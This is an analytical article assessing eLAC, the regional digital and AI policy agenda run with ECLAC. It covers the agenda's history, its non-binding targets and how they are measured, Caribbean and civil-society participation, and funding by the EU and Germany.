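# Criticisms and assessments of eLAC, the digital and AI agenda of Latin America and the Caribbean

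## What eLAC is and what it would mean for it to work

eLAC, the Digital Agenda for Latin America and the Caribbean, is a series of regional plans in which governments set common goals for internet access, digital public services, online business and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). Governments adopted the first plan in 2005. They have replaced it every two to five years since then, naming each version after the year in which it ends, and the newest, eLAC2028, dates from 2 December 2026. The UN Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean (ECLAC, or CEPAL in Spanish) serves as technical secretariat. The commitments are non-binding: they create no legal duty, and a government that ignores them pays no penalty.

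eLAC is hard to judge because no part of it has power over the member governments, and the outcomes they hope to improve, such as broadband coverage or the population's digital skills, change for many reasons unrelated to a regional agenda. Whether eLAC works also depends on what one means by working, as well as on the facts.

### From Florianópolis to eLAC2026

According to ECLAC's *eLAC*, a history on the commission's website, the region's governments first set out a common position in July 2000, when they approved the Florianópolis Declaration on using information technology for development at a meeting convened by Brazil and ECLAC. The larger push came from the UN's World Summit on the Information Society, held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. *eLAC Action Plans*, a personal account by Hilbert, one of the ECLAC staff who designed the process, dates the idea of a regional plan to 2002.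 Latin American and Caribbean diplomats, in Geneva for weeks of summit negotiations, met regularly over lunch and came to think that any global compromise would be too generic for their concerns. In June 2005, governments approved the plan, known as eLAC2007, at a conference in Rio de Janeiro to prepare for the Tunis phase.

Hilbert highlights two features of that first plan. Every goal either had a number attached or named a concrete next step. The plan was also meant to be a "metaplatform", meaning that eLAC would coordinate others' projects and run none of its own. For instance, a regional e-government network led the work on goal 15, and an association of advanced research networks took part in goal 10. Hilbert says of the talks on the second plan that the concrete activities already existed.

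eLAC2010 followed in San Salvador in February 2008. ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, records the approval of eLAC2015 in Lima in November 2010 and of a work plan for its last years in Montevideo in 2013. Governments then adopted eLAC2018 in Mexico City in 2015, eLAC2020 in Cartagena in 2018, eLAC2022 at an online conference in 2020, eLAC2024 in Montevideo in 2022 and eLAC2026 in Santiago in November 2024.

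### Who does what

ECLAC's *Report of the Ninth Ministerial Conference on the Information Society* (2025) sets out the rules that governments agreed in Santiago. The highest body is the Ministerial Conference, the meeting of governments that adopts each agenda. It is also responsible for evaluating whether countries have achieved the agreed objectives, and it can change the follow-up arrangements. Between conferences, a group of countries called the Presiding Officers supervises the work. They approve working groups, draw up a programme and represent eLAC in other forums. They may also admit companies, technical bodies, international organisations and civil society groups as observers. The rules provide for eight Presiding Officers, two from each of four subregions, but the Santiago conference elected seven. Chile is the chair, and neither Mexico nor any country of the Central American isthmus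 is a member.

Each country names an institution or a person as its focal point, to organise its part in the process and identify possible coordinators for the working groups. Most of the practical cooperation is supposed to happen in these groups. Countries designate the participants, a coordinator leads, and the group takes on a specific task. *Una plataforma de diálogo y de cooperación para la transformación digital* (Llinás Vargas, 2026) lists four groups as of April 2026: one on AI, one on the digital economy, one on "meaningful connectivity" (access that is good and affordable enough to be of real use) and one for the Caribbean. Marco Llinás Vargas directs the ECLAC division that looks after eLAC.

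ECLAC organises the meetings, writes studies and develops indicators. It runs the Digital Development Observatory, a data platform for tracking progress towards the agenda, which covers 33 countries with at least 83 indicators, 15 of them on AI. A Measurement Commission, which ECLAC lists among eLAC's organs, also monitors progress. The governments that make the commitments therefore also judge whether they have kept them, largely using data from the body that helps them run the process. This is fairly common among intergovernmental organisations, but the Santiago rules do not provide for an outside evaluator, and this matters more where no court or penalty enforces a commitment.

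### The São Paulo conference

ECLAC and Brazil's science ministry organised the tenth Ministerial Conference, held in São Paulo on 1 and 2 December 2026. Sociedad Noticias' *CEPAL reunirá a países de América Latina y el Caribe en Brasil* (2026), published beforehand, listed eight sessions on subjects ranging from digital sovereignty and computing power to jobs, democracy and AI governance. Governments adopted eLAC2028 at the close. Its full name is now the Digital and Artificial Intelligence Agenda for Latin America and the Caribbean, and it has 36 objectives, according to *América Latina busca estrechar colaboración para dar impulso a la IA* (2026), a Deutsche Welle report on the site of the Chilean broadcaster 24 Horas. eLAC2026 had 38 objectives. La Estrella de Panamá's *América Latina pacta su hoja de ruta hacia la soberanía digital* (2026) reported that 24 of the region's 33 countries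 approved the new agenda and that Brazil now holds the chair.

eLAC's ambition has changed along with its name. In its position paper for the conference, ECLAC argued that wider internet access and digitised procedures are no longer enough, and that the region should capture more of the value that AI creates. Llinás Vargas told the news agency EFE that Latin America does not need to be present in every link of the AI supply chain, only in those where it has an advantage, such as farming applications. According to 24 Horas, one of the documents ECLAC presented in São Paulo combines the follow-up of eLAC2026 with the groundwork for eLAC2028, so the same authors report on how the old agenda went and make the case for the new one.

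### Four meanings of "effective"

The claim that eLAC is effective may mean only that activities took place, such as ministers meeting, a working group publishing a guide or officials attending a course. It may instead mean that countries changed their policies, for example through a new law, strategy or budget. A stronger claim is that conditions improved for people and firms, for example because more households are online or public services are better. The strongest claim is that eLAC caused the improvement. This requires showing that the improvement would not have happened without eLAC, which is known as the problem of attribution.

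The UN Office of Internal Oversight Services' *Evaluation of the Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean* (2015) takes a similar approach, drawing a "programme impact pathway" for ECLAC's work as a whole. The pathway leads from forums, research and advice to meetings and reports, then to greater awareness among policymakers, then to policies that member states formulate, and finally to sustainable and equitable development. Each link is an assumption that needs to be checked. Evaluators can ask about causation early in the pathway, by examining whether eLAC brought about a policy before asking whether the policy did any good.

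Suppose a country adopts a national AI strategy a year after its officials joined eLAC's working group on AI. By the first meaning, eLAC had succeeded before the strategy existed, because the group had met. The group has also produced a guide for public bodies that want to use AI. Llinás Vargas describes a process of three phases and ten steps, in which an agency defines the problem, compares AI with solutions that do not need it, and passes decision points along the way. By the second meaning, the strategy counts as a success only if it changes what the government does, so a strategy without a budget or a responsible office would not count.

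Checking the third meaning requires looking at clinics, schools and firms some years later. A better score on the Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA), which rates countries' readiness for AI, would not be enough. The index partly measures governance and regulation, so a new strategy could raise a country's score before anybody was better off.

The fourth requires knowing what the country would have done had the group never met, and there are many other possible explanations for its strategy. In September 2024 the members of the UN adopted the Global Digital Compact, which the Secretary-General's technology envoy presented to the Santiago conference as the first universal agreement on AI. *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap*, a news report from SciDev.Net, describes a regional AI plan that 20 countries agreed to. A change of government or a neighbour's strategy might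 have mattered more than either. Even if a country joined the working group before adopting its strategy, that proves little, because a ministry already planning a strategy has good reason to send someone to the group.

An evaluator could collect better evidence by dating the drafts of the strategy, comparing them with the group's guide, asking the drafters what they had used, and comparing the countries that joined the group with those that didn't. The comparison between countries would be rough, because thirty-three countries make a small sample, the absentees probably differ from the participants in size and money, and officials who never attended can still read the guide. Tracing an idea from a meeting into a draft is perhaps the most one can hope for, and it would support the claim that eLAC contributed to a strategy, but hardly the claim that it was decisive. The metaplatform design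 makes evaluation harder still, because if eLAC coordinates projects that other organisations run, an evaluator has to separate the effect of the coordination from the effect of the projects.

Although eLAC is non-binding, it could plausibly influence policy, because people who want a certain policy at home can cite the regional commitment when they argue for it. One interviewee in *Analysis of participation and incidence in the eLAC process* (2008), a study by the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international civil society network, and the Third World Institute (ITeM), spoke of eLAC's "argumentative" importance. This kind of influence may be real but barely show up in the statistics.

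This test may be too strict if eLAC exists for dialogue, since a useful meeting would then already be a result. Virginia Pardo of Uruguay, the country that chaired eLAC from 2022 to 2024, called it "fundamentally a space for dialogue and collaborative action", in remarks that eTrade for all republished. The objection is somewhat persuasive for the working groups but less so for the agendas, because governments wrote ten numerical targets into eLAC2026, most of them for things like network coverage and digital skills. By setting such targets, governments accepted that eLAC should be judged partly on those conditions.

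### Who has assessed eLAC

Nobody appears to have published an independent evaluation of eLAC as a whole. The existing assessments come from people with a stake in the process or from outsiders writing about other subjects.

ECLAC has written more about eLAC than any other body. Besides the follow-up of eLAC2026, it published a monitoring report on eLAC2010 with a section on eLAC as a coordination mechanism. No other body has the same data or memory of the process, but ECLAC is partly reviewing its own work. Its more promotional texts use only the first meaning of effectiveness. ECLAC's *eLAC* (2026), a briefing note on two decades of the agenda, calls it the region's leading platform for digital cooperation and supports this with a list of tools (a policy laboratory, a school for officials, the Observatory), but names no national policy that changed as a result.

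Hilbert, who helped build eLAC and later taught at the University of California, comes closest to giving an academic verdict on it. He calls it a success story because it has outlasted administrations, personalities and sources of funding. Its endurance is decent evidence that governments value the meetings, or at least that the meetings take little effort or money, but it doesn't show whether eLAC has improved internet access or digital skills.

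Evaluators of single projects form another group, and their clients usually have a stake in the findings. CEPAL (2013) covered the impact of @LIS2, a European Union programme that helped to fund eLAC. Its opening pages carry praise from the head of ECLAC, which received the funding, and from an official of the European Commission, which provided it. Cardenas Arancibia (2021), in *Assessment of Development Account Project 16/17 Y*, evaluated an ECLAC project that used big data to measure the digital economy. She was an external consultant but worked under the general guidance of ECLAC's deputy executive secretary for management. An evaluator in that position can still be frank, but she assessed only one project, and a project's success is little evidence that the wider agenda works.

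The UN's oversight bodies are more independent of ECLAC's management, and they assessed the commission as a whole. The UN Joint Inspection Unit (2020) reviewed its governance and administration, while the UN Office of Internal Oversight Services looked more closely at results. Three quarters of the member states and regional organisations it interviewed cited ECLAC as a relevant and credible source of expertise, and the office concluded that ECLAC had helped governments reach regional decisions in some important areas. It also found that ECLAC collected and used data on outcomes inconsistently and evaluated too little of its work. Member states, whose views matter most here, returned only 189 of 1,266 questionnaires in the survey behind these findings.

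Civil society has been the most critical. APC (2007) complained that the first plan left little room for outside groups. In mid-2008, a few months after governments had adopted the second of what are now nine agendas, APC and ITeM asked people active in the region's technology policy how relevant they found eLAC. Of the 56 who answered, 25 said "medium", 19 "high" or "very high" and 12 "low". Another 29 skipped the question, which APC and ITeM thought might reflect how little many of them knew of the process. Based on interviews, they described eLAC as a political exercise in drafting commitments that had yet to produce palpable results. APC had its own stake in eLAC, since civil society groups had just chosen it as their link to the follow-up mechanism, and it commissioned the study partly to plan its role there.

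## Whether non-binding commitments are carried out and measured

eLAC2026 is the best agenda on which to test whether governments keep promises that no law obliges them to keep. Its two years have just ended, and governments attached numbers to part of it.

### What governments agreed to in Santiago

Governments adopted eLAC2026 through the Santiago Declaration, which ECLAC printed in its report of the conference. The declaration ends with seven numbered operative paragraphs, in which governments state what they resolve to do. Two of these concern the governments' own conduct. In one they adopt the agenda, and in the other they resolve to go on strengthening "regional activities for digital cooperation". In four others they thank Chile and Brazil as hosts and recognise the work of Uruguay and ECLAC. In the remaining paragraph they recognise the companies, civil society groups and development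 banks that took part in the drafting, and invite them to help put the agreements into practice.

Parliaments do not have to ratify the declaration, and governments accepted no reporting duties, national targets, budget or penalties. They come closest to promising money in objective 7 of the agenda, on institutions for digital policy, which mentions "securing commensurate resources" without specifying an amount or who would pay.

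The follow-up rules require just as little. The listed functions of a country's focal point do not include reporting what the country has done. Governments agreed only that "the necessary efforts will be made" through the Observatory to track progress, and this wording does not specify who will make them.

Most of eLAC's commitments are too vague to check, though commitments can be precise without being legally binding. At least 21 of the 31 goals in the previous agenda, eLAC2024, which appears in ECLAC's *Report of the Eighth Ministerial Conference on the Information Society* (2023), begin with the word "promote". A ministry can promote digital accessibility by holding a seminar, so it is hard to see how a government could fail to meet such a goal. The 38 objectives of eLAC2026 are hardly more precise, but governments also added ten numerical targets, moving some way back towards the checkable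 goals of the first plan.

### Can a promise without a duty change policy?

The sceptical argument is that eLAC can be expected to have very little effect, because governments have no duty to carry it out and face no consequences if they don't. It also assumes that governments rarely make difficult or expensive changes unless they have a duty to or would face consequences for not making them.

The Santiago texts clearly impose no duty to act. Inaction may still have consequences, because a government can suffer embarrassment as well as penalties. ECLAC defends the process by pointing to common priorities, exchanges of experience and joint initiatives, none of which needs legal force. Comparable statistics from ECLAC would also help people who cite a regional goal in their own country, because these people could show a minister that neighbouring countries are ahead.

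This reply is plausible, but it works only if people can tell which government has fallen behind, and governments set the eLAC2026 targets in a way that prevents this. According to a note under the list of targets, the benchmarks "are regional rather than national". If household broadband in the region stalls at 67% when the target is 70%, no particular government has missed its target. Critics can still compare countries with the Observatory, whose indicators, according to slides from CEPAL (2026), distinguish urban from rural areas and break the figures down by gender, age and socioeconomic level. A poor position in such a comparison is awkward for a government, but less awkward than breaking a national promise would be, and eLAC2026 contains no national promises.

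Countries start from such different levels that a single target for all of them would be trivial for Chile and out of reach for Haiti. But each government could have set its own target, as governments do for emissions under the Paris climate agreement. The commitments are not legally binding, and without national targets governments also avoid most of the peer pressure that might have replaced a legal duty.

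Ministers often want faster internet or better online services for their own reasons and may lack only the knowledge to provide them. The claim that governments make difficult changes only under pressure is therefore the weakest part of the sceptical case. In 2023, for example, 17 of the region's 33 countries had a cybersecurity strategy. The others can write one at modest cost and borrow from those 17, so a working group could make a real difference. It can do far less for mobile coverage, which depends on whether operators expect to earn back what they spend on masts.

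However, this defence makes it harder to credit eLAC with anything. If governments promise mainly what they already intended to do, they will keep their promises even though eLAC has changed nothing. Hilbert's recollection that the concrete activities for the second plan already existed suggests that this may have happened. Hilbert admires eLAC and had no motive to invent a detail that weakens its claim to credit. Reports on such a plan could count finished projects as achievements even though they would have gone ahead anyway.

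ECLAC's ideas have influenced how specialists frame digital governance. *Estudio para un modelo de gobernanza digital en Iberoamérica* (Basco and Garnero, 2026), published by the Ibero-American General Secretariat (SEGIB), discusses ECLAC's contribution to the concept alongside that of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich economies. This influence falls well short of evidence that a ministry changed a policy because of eLAC.

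It is also doubtful that a binding agreement would do better. Participants in a round of dialogues held by the UN's development programme (UNDP) and CAF, the region's development bank, concluded that the region needs an institutional renaissance, with stronger public capacities and renewed trust, to manage economic, digital and environmental change at the same time (UNDP, 2026). Their conclusion was about governance in general and did not single out eLAC. But if ministries are short of staff and money, a binding agreement would give them obligations they could not meet.

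National plans have the same problem. On the Observatory's front page, ECLAC includes an indicator for how many of 18 countries have a national digital agenda with no budget. A government needs nobody's consent to fund its own agenda. If it still leaves that agenda without money, the regional agenda's non-binding status can hardly be the main reason little of it is carried out. A lack of money or political priority would explain both problems.

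### The ten targets

ECLAC's *Digital Agenda for Latin America and the Caribbean (eLAC2026)* (2024) lists the ten targets with governments' starting figures. The last column below is calculated by subtraction.

| Regional target for 2026 | Baseline | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Double the population covered by 5G mobile networks | 36% (2023) | +36 points, to 72% |
| 70% of households with fixed broadband | 66% (2023) | +4 points |
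| Average fixed broadband download speed of 100 megabits per second (Mbps) | 85 Mbps (2024) | +15 Mbps |
| Average mobile broadband download speed of 33 Mbps | 28 Mbps (2024) | +5 Mbps |
| 20 countries improve their rank in the UN's E-Government Development Index | 13 countries (2022–2024) | +7 countries |
| 52% of companies with e-commerce operations | 50% (2023) | +2 points |
| 50% of the population with basic digital skills | 45% (2022) | +5 points |
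| 20% of the population with advanced digital skills | 14% (2022) | +6 points |
| 30 countries with a national cybersecurity strategy | 17 of 33 (2023) | +13 countries |
| 6 countries ranked as "pioneers" in the AI index ILIA | 3 countries (2023) | +3 countries |

Four of the ten targets in eLAC2026 concern networks. The agenda also has objectives for online health care, child safety, public procurement and personal data, but no targets for them. The lack of a target for personal data is odd, since ECLAC already counts the countries that have a data protection law (24 of 33) and a target would have needed no new statistics.

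The targets vary widely in ambition. Thirteen more cybersecurity strategies in about three years would be a large change, but governments aimed to raise the share of firms that take orders online by only two percentage points, which may be too small a change to detect. If statisticians surveyed separate random samples of 2,500 firms in 2023 and 2026, and the true share was near one half, each result would have a margin of error of about 2 points, and the difference between them would have a margin of about 2.8. A rise from 50% to 52% could then be chance. The real surveys may be larger, but they come from different national systems, and speakers at the 2022 conference in Montevideo described the region's output and quality of digital statistics as mixed.

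The low targets for e-commerce and household broadband also weaken a common argument for keeping commitments non-binding, that governments can set ambitious targets when they face no penalty for missing them. Officials may still have feared the embarrassment of missing a target, or they may simply have projected the existing trend.

eLAC2026 gives one baseline figure for each target and no earlier ones, so readers cannot tell whether existing trends would be enough to meet the targets. For example, if household broadband had been growing by two percentage points a year before 2023, the same pace would take it from 66% to 72% by 2026, above the 70% target, without any change in policy. If growth had stopped, reaching 70% would require a real effort.

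The e-government target is flawed in a different way because it relies on the UN index, which ranks all 193 member states, so a country can rise only by overtaking another. A country may slip despite putting dozens of services online if others move faster, or rise without doing anything because others got worse. The target also doesn't account for how far countries move. It would be met if twenty countries each gained one place while the other thirteen fell by thirty.

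For 5G, governments measured coverage, the share of people who live where a signal reaches, but use can lag far behind coverage. At the Montevideo conference, speakers said mobile broadband reached 95% of the region's inhabitants but only 50% were using it. They attributed the gap partly to device prices and people's lack of awareness of what the internet offers. The region could double its 5G coverage and still have a similar gap.

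### Which countries count, and how much

The 5G baseline of 36% comes from eight countries: Argentina, Brazil, Chile, the Dominican Republic, Guatemala, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay. Colombia and all of the English-speaking Caribbean are missing. The figure for advanced digital skills comes from nine countries, and Jamaica is the only one from the English-speaking Caribbean. If ECLAC later adds countries as their data improve, the averages will change even if no country's own figure does. A fair comparison would have to use the same eight countries for 5G and the same nine for digital skills.

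The method of averaging matters as much as the choice of countries. In an invented example, three countries have 200, 100 and 10 million people, and 5G reaches 40%, 30% and 20% of their populations, respectively. It therefore covers 80 + 30 + 2 = 112 million people out of 310 million, or 36%. If coverage rises to 90% in the largest country and 42% in the middle one but stays at 20% in the smallest, the total doubles to 180 + 42 + 2 = 224 million. Governments would have met the target even though the smallest country gained nothing and the middle one gained little.

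An unweighted average, which counts each country equally whatever its size, gives a different result from the same data. It rises from 30% to about 51%, short of the 60% needed to double. The two methods can also disagree in the opposite direction. If coverage stays at 40% in the largest country, reaches 40% in the middle one and goes from 20% to 100% in the smallest, the unweighted average doubles to 60%, but the number of people covered rises only from 112 to 130 million.

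eLAC2026 does not settle which method applies. Governments promised to double "the population covered", and the indicator is a percentage of the total population, so the natural reading is to count people. Yet the notes under the targets refer to "regional averages" and to an average for eight countries, with no mention of weights. If ECLAC counts people, Brazil and Mexico will largely decide the result, since they hold more than two thirds of the inhabitants of the eight countries. An unweighted average would give Uruguay, with about three and a half million people, the same influence as Brazil. Either choice is defensible, but ECLAC should have stated it before the results came in, because afterwards it could pick the more flattering one. The same gap affects the targets for average connection speed.

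### What the monitoring shows

ECLAC presented its follow-up of eLAC2026 in São Paulo, but results for the ten targets do not appear to have circulated more widely by early December 2026. The Observatory's front page gives counts of laws and strategies but no results for the targets. Without those results, it is not possible to tell whether any of the targets were met.

Even a full set of figures would probably have been provisional, because the conference took place a month before the target year ended and official statistics are published late. When governments adopted eLAC2026 in November 2024, they used figures from 2022 for digital skills and from 2023 for 5G. If the delays are unchanged, the newest figures in December 2026 would describe skills in 2024 and 5G coverage in 2025. A final assessment of skills would have to wait until about 2028, when eLAC2028 is due to end. The count of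 cybersecurity strategies is much less affected, because it depends on whether each government has published one.

The old baselines also make it harder to judge how much progress is due to eLAC2026, because they include gains made before it existed. Progress on skills between 2022 and late 2024 counts towards the target. For 5G, about a year of earlier progress counts, from a time when several countries were still building their first networks.

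Earlier rounds give little reason to expect that the Ministerial Conference will press the matter. It is formally responsible for evaluating whether countries achieved the objectives, yet neither the Montevideo agenda of 2022 nor the Santiago agenda of 2024 had an item for assessing the plan that was about to expire. Both had items for ECLAC's position paper, panel discussions and adopting the next plan. During the opening session in Santiago, Virginia Pardo of Uruguay presented what the minutes call a detailed report on eLAC2024. The minutes mention activities, namely the working groups, the launch of the Observatory and a new committee to assess implementation, but not how many of the 31 goals countries had reached. Most of the goals begin with "promote", so it is unclear how anyone could have determined whether they were reached.

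Governments then carried some goals over. In 2022 they committed to adopting digital systems for public procurement to ensure transparency, citizen oversight and accountability, and in 2024 they adopted the same goal in almost the same words. Procurement reform takes longer than two years, so the repetition need not mean failure. But if governments renew a goal without first recording each country's progress, the renewal doesn't show whether the original commitment had any effect.

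ECLAC reviews policies as well as statistics. According to ECLAC's summary, its position paper for Santiago covers the digital strategies that countries are carrying out and recommends ways to make them more effective. Such a review is useful to officials who want to learn from neighbouring countries. Attributing results to eLAC would take more evidence than the minutes on eLAC2024 or the regional averages of eLAC2026 provide.

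Cybersecurity offers the best chance of showing that eLAC commitments influence national policy. Sixteen countries had no cybersecurity strategy in 2023. ECLAC could list those that have adopted one since and trace each strategy's origins through its drafts and drafters. With so few cases, a small team could finish in a few months. Governments have already agreed to this kind of work in principle, since objective 8 of eLAC2026 includes assessing the impact of policies, programmes and projects.

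## Who takes part and who pays

Every government in the region can attend eLAC's Ministerial Conference, but many do not, and attending does not guarantee influence. One government may send a single official for two days, while another sends a team that can negotiate the wording and wins a place among the Presiding Officers. These differences matter most for the Caribbean, which has nearly half of the 33 member countries.

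### Which countries came

ECLAC's report on the November 2024 Santiago conference lists 22 of the region's 33 countries as present. Eight were Caribbean: Cuba, the Dominican Republic and six of the 14 countries that belong to the Caribbean Community (CARICOM), a bloc of mostly English-speaking states. Of the 19 countries outside CARICOM, only Argentina, Nicaragua and Venezuela were absent.

ECLAC's staff have also published higher figures. *The eLAC Action Plan for the Caribbean*, a set of slides by the ECLAC economist Herakleous, reports 11 Caribbean nations and more than 30 Caribbean participants. An ECLAC press release (2024) reports 23 Latin American and Caribbean countries, one more than the official report. Even 23 is too few to match Herakleous's count, because the official report names 14 countries outside the Caribbean, and 11 Caribbean ones would bring the total to 25. Herakleous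 does not explain the count, which may include Caribbean territories that are not independent states, people who joined online, or delegates who registered but did not attend.

The official report is the safer source for which countries attended because it lists each one. It is less reliable for individuals because it reproduces what participants entered in a register and lists fewer than 200 people, while ECLAC counted more than 350 attendees.

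La Estrella de Panamá gives only the total number of countries that approved eLAC2028 in São Paulo, which was 24. At least five of them must be CARICOM members, because only 19 of the region's countries are outside the bloc. The number could be as high as fourteen, so the total does not show whether CARICOM's participation has grown since Santiago.

### Who could negotiate

The delegations in Santiago differed even more than the attendance. The figures below come from counting the names in ECLAC's participant list.

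| Group | Countries in the region | Present in 2024 | Delegates listed | Delegates per country present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARICOM members | 14 | 6 | 9 | 1.5 |
| Cuba and the Dominican Republic | 2 | 2 | 12 | 6.0 |
| All other countries | 17 | 14 | 76 | 5.4 |

Antigua and Barbuda, Grenada, Jamaica, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines each sent one person. Brazil sent eleven, from seven ministries and agencies, including its data protection authority and its human rights ministry. The agenda covers subjects including health records, public procurement and AI, and a single telecommunications official can hardly negotiate all of them in detail. The problem extends beyond the Caribbean. Bolivia, which has more people than the six CARICOM countries together, also sent one person.

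Nobody appears to have asked the absent governments why they stayed away. Cost is the most likely reason, because the eLAC rules make each country's focal point responsible for providing "the means to ensure the country's representation". Many Latin American governments kept the cost down by using diplomats who already lived in Santiago. At least 23 of the listed delegates worked at embassies there, including all three Cubans and half of Mexico's team of eight. No CARICOM delegation listed any embassy staff. Embassy staff explain only part of the gap. Without them, and leaving out Chile as the host, the other 15 countries still averaged 3.7 delegates.

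The evidence that language limits participation is weaker. ECLAC wrote the conference report in Spanish and then translated it into English, which suggests that Spanish is the main working language. This doesn't show that language kept anyone away, and officials from Jamaica and from Trinidad and Tobago spoke on the panels.

CARICOM's own plans may leave officials less time for eLAC. Herakleous mentions two, a cyber resilience strategy running to 2030 and an action plan on cybersecurity and cybercrime. A ministry with few staff could sensibly give priority to plans written for countries like its own. But Herakleous presents the CARICOM plans as work for eLAC to build on, and reports growing Caribbean interest in the agenda.

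### Office and influence

The Caribbean is better represented in eLAC's formal posts. Trinidad and Tobago is one of the six vice-chairs that ECLAC announced in Santiago. It held a similar post in 2008, when each of the four subregions had one seat on the executive committee.

The current rules give each subregion two seats. The Dominican Republic, another vice-chair, is a Caribbean country but also belongs to the Central American Integration System, and the conference report doesn't state which subregion it represents. If it represents the Caribbean, then the Caribbean has both of its seats and the subregion of Central America and Mexico has none. If it represents Central America and Mexico, then each of the two subregions has one seat. Either way, the Southern Cone has three seats (Brazil, Chile and Uruguay), one more than the rules allow. The conference elected the officers at the start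 and adopted the rules at the end, but this would excuse the mismatch only if the earlier rules were different.

Holding a vice-chair also does not guarantee influence over the agenda. *Towards a New Regional Digital Agenda*, a set of slides by Alexander, an official at ECLAC's Caribbean headquarters, described a draft of eLAC2026 with 35 objectives. Governments adopted 38, so some proposals to change the draft succeeded, but the conference report does not record who made them. The adopted text contains no visible sign of Caribbean governments' influence. None of its objectives mentions small island states or natural disasters, two obvious Caribbean concerns, although these governments may not have asked for such wording or may have been content with a general reference to "resilient" infrastructure.

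The best evidence of Caribbean influence came after the conference. On 28 January 2025, at their first meeting, the Presiding Officers set up a working group for the Caribbean. According to Herakleous, it has subgroups on AI, on digital sovereignty and cybersecurity, and on e-governance. Their first proposals included a study of "data embassies", in which a country stores its data abroad but keeps legal control over it. This is sensible for an island where one hurricane could destroy the main data centre. The subgroups also proposed discussing a Caribbean large language model and assessing what legal and political conditions each country would need to introduce electronic identity cards.

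A separate group lets small states choose their own subjects, but it may also keep those subjects out of the main agenda, where larger delegations settle the wording. A fair test would be whether eLAC2028 includes any of the group's proposals.

### Civil society's access

Civil society groups have wanted a formal role since the early agendas. Before the 2008 San Salvador conference, they proposed that one of their organisations join eLAC's coordinating body with the same authority as a government. Some governments did not support the proposal, and the conference agreed to an observer instead, without defining the observer's powers.

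APC and ITeM carried out their study a few months later. They sent an online questionnaire in Spanish to 286 people drawn from mailing lists, the accreditation list for San Salvador and APC's own membership. In two weeks 85 people replied, 53 of them in full. The researchers also interviewed five people who knew the process well.

Of the 53 respondents who answered the question, 32 called civil society's influence on the regional plans average, 14 called it low or nil, and 7 called it high. Forty-seven wanted civil society to have a larger place in decision-making bodies, and nobody wanted a smaller one. Government officials were more positive about civil society's part in eLAC than people from civil society were. Nine of 15 officials called it very or somewhat relevant, compared with 11 of 24 people from civil society. As APC and ITeM acknowledged, the officials knew that civil society organisations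 were asking the questions, which may have made their answers more favourable.

Respondents said the main obstacles were a lack of money and staff, too few openings for participation, and weak political will. One interviewee complained that nobody had ever clearly established or announced the rules for civil society's participation. The researchers asked for the list of participants in the first ministerial conference and the list of people ECLAC had consulted on the second plan, but received neither.

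The study is a useful record of what insiders thought in 2008, but it does not represent civil society across the region. The researchers invited people who already followed the subject, and fewer than a third replied. The questionnaire was in Spanish, so it was unlikely to reach many people in the English-speaking Caribbean. The seven countries with the most replies were all Latin American.

Civil society's formal position has since weakened in one respect. Under the 2008 text, eLAC was to request the participation of one regional civil society body, which civil society organisations would choose by consensus. Under the 2024 rules, the Presiding Officers "may allow" civil society groups to observe. More than one group can now be admitted, but none has a guaranteed place, and governments decide which to admit.

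Of the 37 panellists in Santiago, only Valeria Betancourt of APC clearly came from civil society. She represented a committee of the regional Internet Governance Forum. Five panellists came from technology and telecommunications companies or their trade associations, including Google, Amazon Web Services and Telefónica. But speaking on a panel is a poor measure of influence over a text, and governments did thank civil society for its part in drafting eLAC2026. They did not name the groups involved or say what those groups had changed.

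Some respondents to the 2008 survey defended the governments' leading role, arguing that governments have to carry out the commitments and will treat them as their own only if they made them. This is a decent argument against giving outside groups a vote, but not against letting them monitor the results. Civil society could be especially useful as a monitor, since the Ministerial Conference has rarely pressed governments about unfinished goals. Other respondents said that officials leave when governments change and that civil society can preserve what those officials learned.

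### Where the money comes from

From early on, the European Commission helped pay for eLAC's core work by financing ECLAC's work as secretariat through @LIS, an information society cooperation programme that preceded @LIS2. According to APC and ITeM, this work included coordinating activities, providing technical resources and monitoring progress. The EU's role was easy to overlook. Respondents to the 2008 survey ranked it only 23rd among the organisations that mattered in regional technology policy, but sixth among those they actually worked with.

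Germany is a more recent partner. ECLAC describes its relationship with the German development ministry, BMZ, as a strategic alliance, and the head of that alliance helped present eLAC's policy laboratory in Santiago. GIZ, the state-owned company that carries out much of Germany's development cooperation, sent an adviser. The EU now also works with the region through a framework for digital cooperation, the EU-LAC Digital Alliance. A project manager from the Digital Alliance attended the conference.

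Some project money comes from the UN's regular budget rather than from foreign donors. The UN Development Account, which draws on that budget, financed the big-data project that Cardenas Arancibia evaluated. Member governments also pay for their own representation and provide officials for the working groups.

ECLAC's conference report gives no figure for the cost of running eLAC or for any donor's share of it, so it is hard to judge how much eLAC depends on donors.

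### Would the work stop without grants?

One interviewee told APC and ITeM that eLAC would not have existed without the EU's interest and its financial support for ECLAC. This is one person's opinion, but the researchers chose their interviewees for their knowledge of the process, and the claim is consistent with the EU's @LIS programme paying for the secretariat's work.

Governments have adopted seven more eLAC agendas since the one they approved in San Salvador, when @LIS was still funding the work. eLAC has therefore outlasted a particular grant, but its survival doesn't show that it could do without grants altogether. The EU continued to support digital cooperation in the region after @LIS, and Germany joined in, so it is hard to identify a period in which eLAC had to manage without donors.

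Some parts of eLAC would probably survive a loss of outside funding better than others. A conference every two years and a small secretariat are fairly cheap, and ECLAC could probably pay for them from its ordinary budget, though they would then be more exposed to any cuts at the UN. The practical services look more vulnerable. eTrade for all lists some of the policy laboratory's products, including a simulator that officials can use to explore how digitalisation affects different economic sectors, and methods for testing new regulations on a small scale. If funding ended, the published guides would remain available, but somebody would still have to update the simulator and teach the courses at eLAC's school for officials.

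Losing grants would therefore be more likely to shrink eLAC than to end it. Shrinking would still be a serious loss, because training and technical help are among the more likely ways for a non-binding agenda to change what a ministry does. An evaluation written when a project closes can describe plans to continue its work, but a follow-up a few years later is needed to see whether those plans succeeded.

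### Do donors choose the priorities?

Donors could steer eLAC even if it would survive without them, and the 2024 timetable may hint at such influence. According to Alexander, the EU and the region were to hold a high-level dialogue on AI and meaningful connectivity in Santiago on 5 and 6 November, the two days before the eLAC conference. ECLAC listed the dialogue separately in the conference website's menu, and both subjects appear in the headings of eLAC2026. The European Commission registered four officials from its delegations in the region, more than any CARICOM government sent.

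But both subjects were already part of eLAC's work. The working groups in Virginia Pardo's report on eLAC2024 had covered them, and Alexander's draft of the agenda already had headings for them. The dialogue may have added money or attention.

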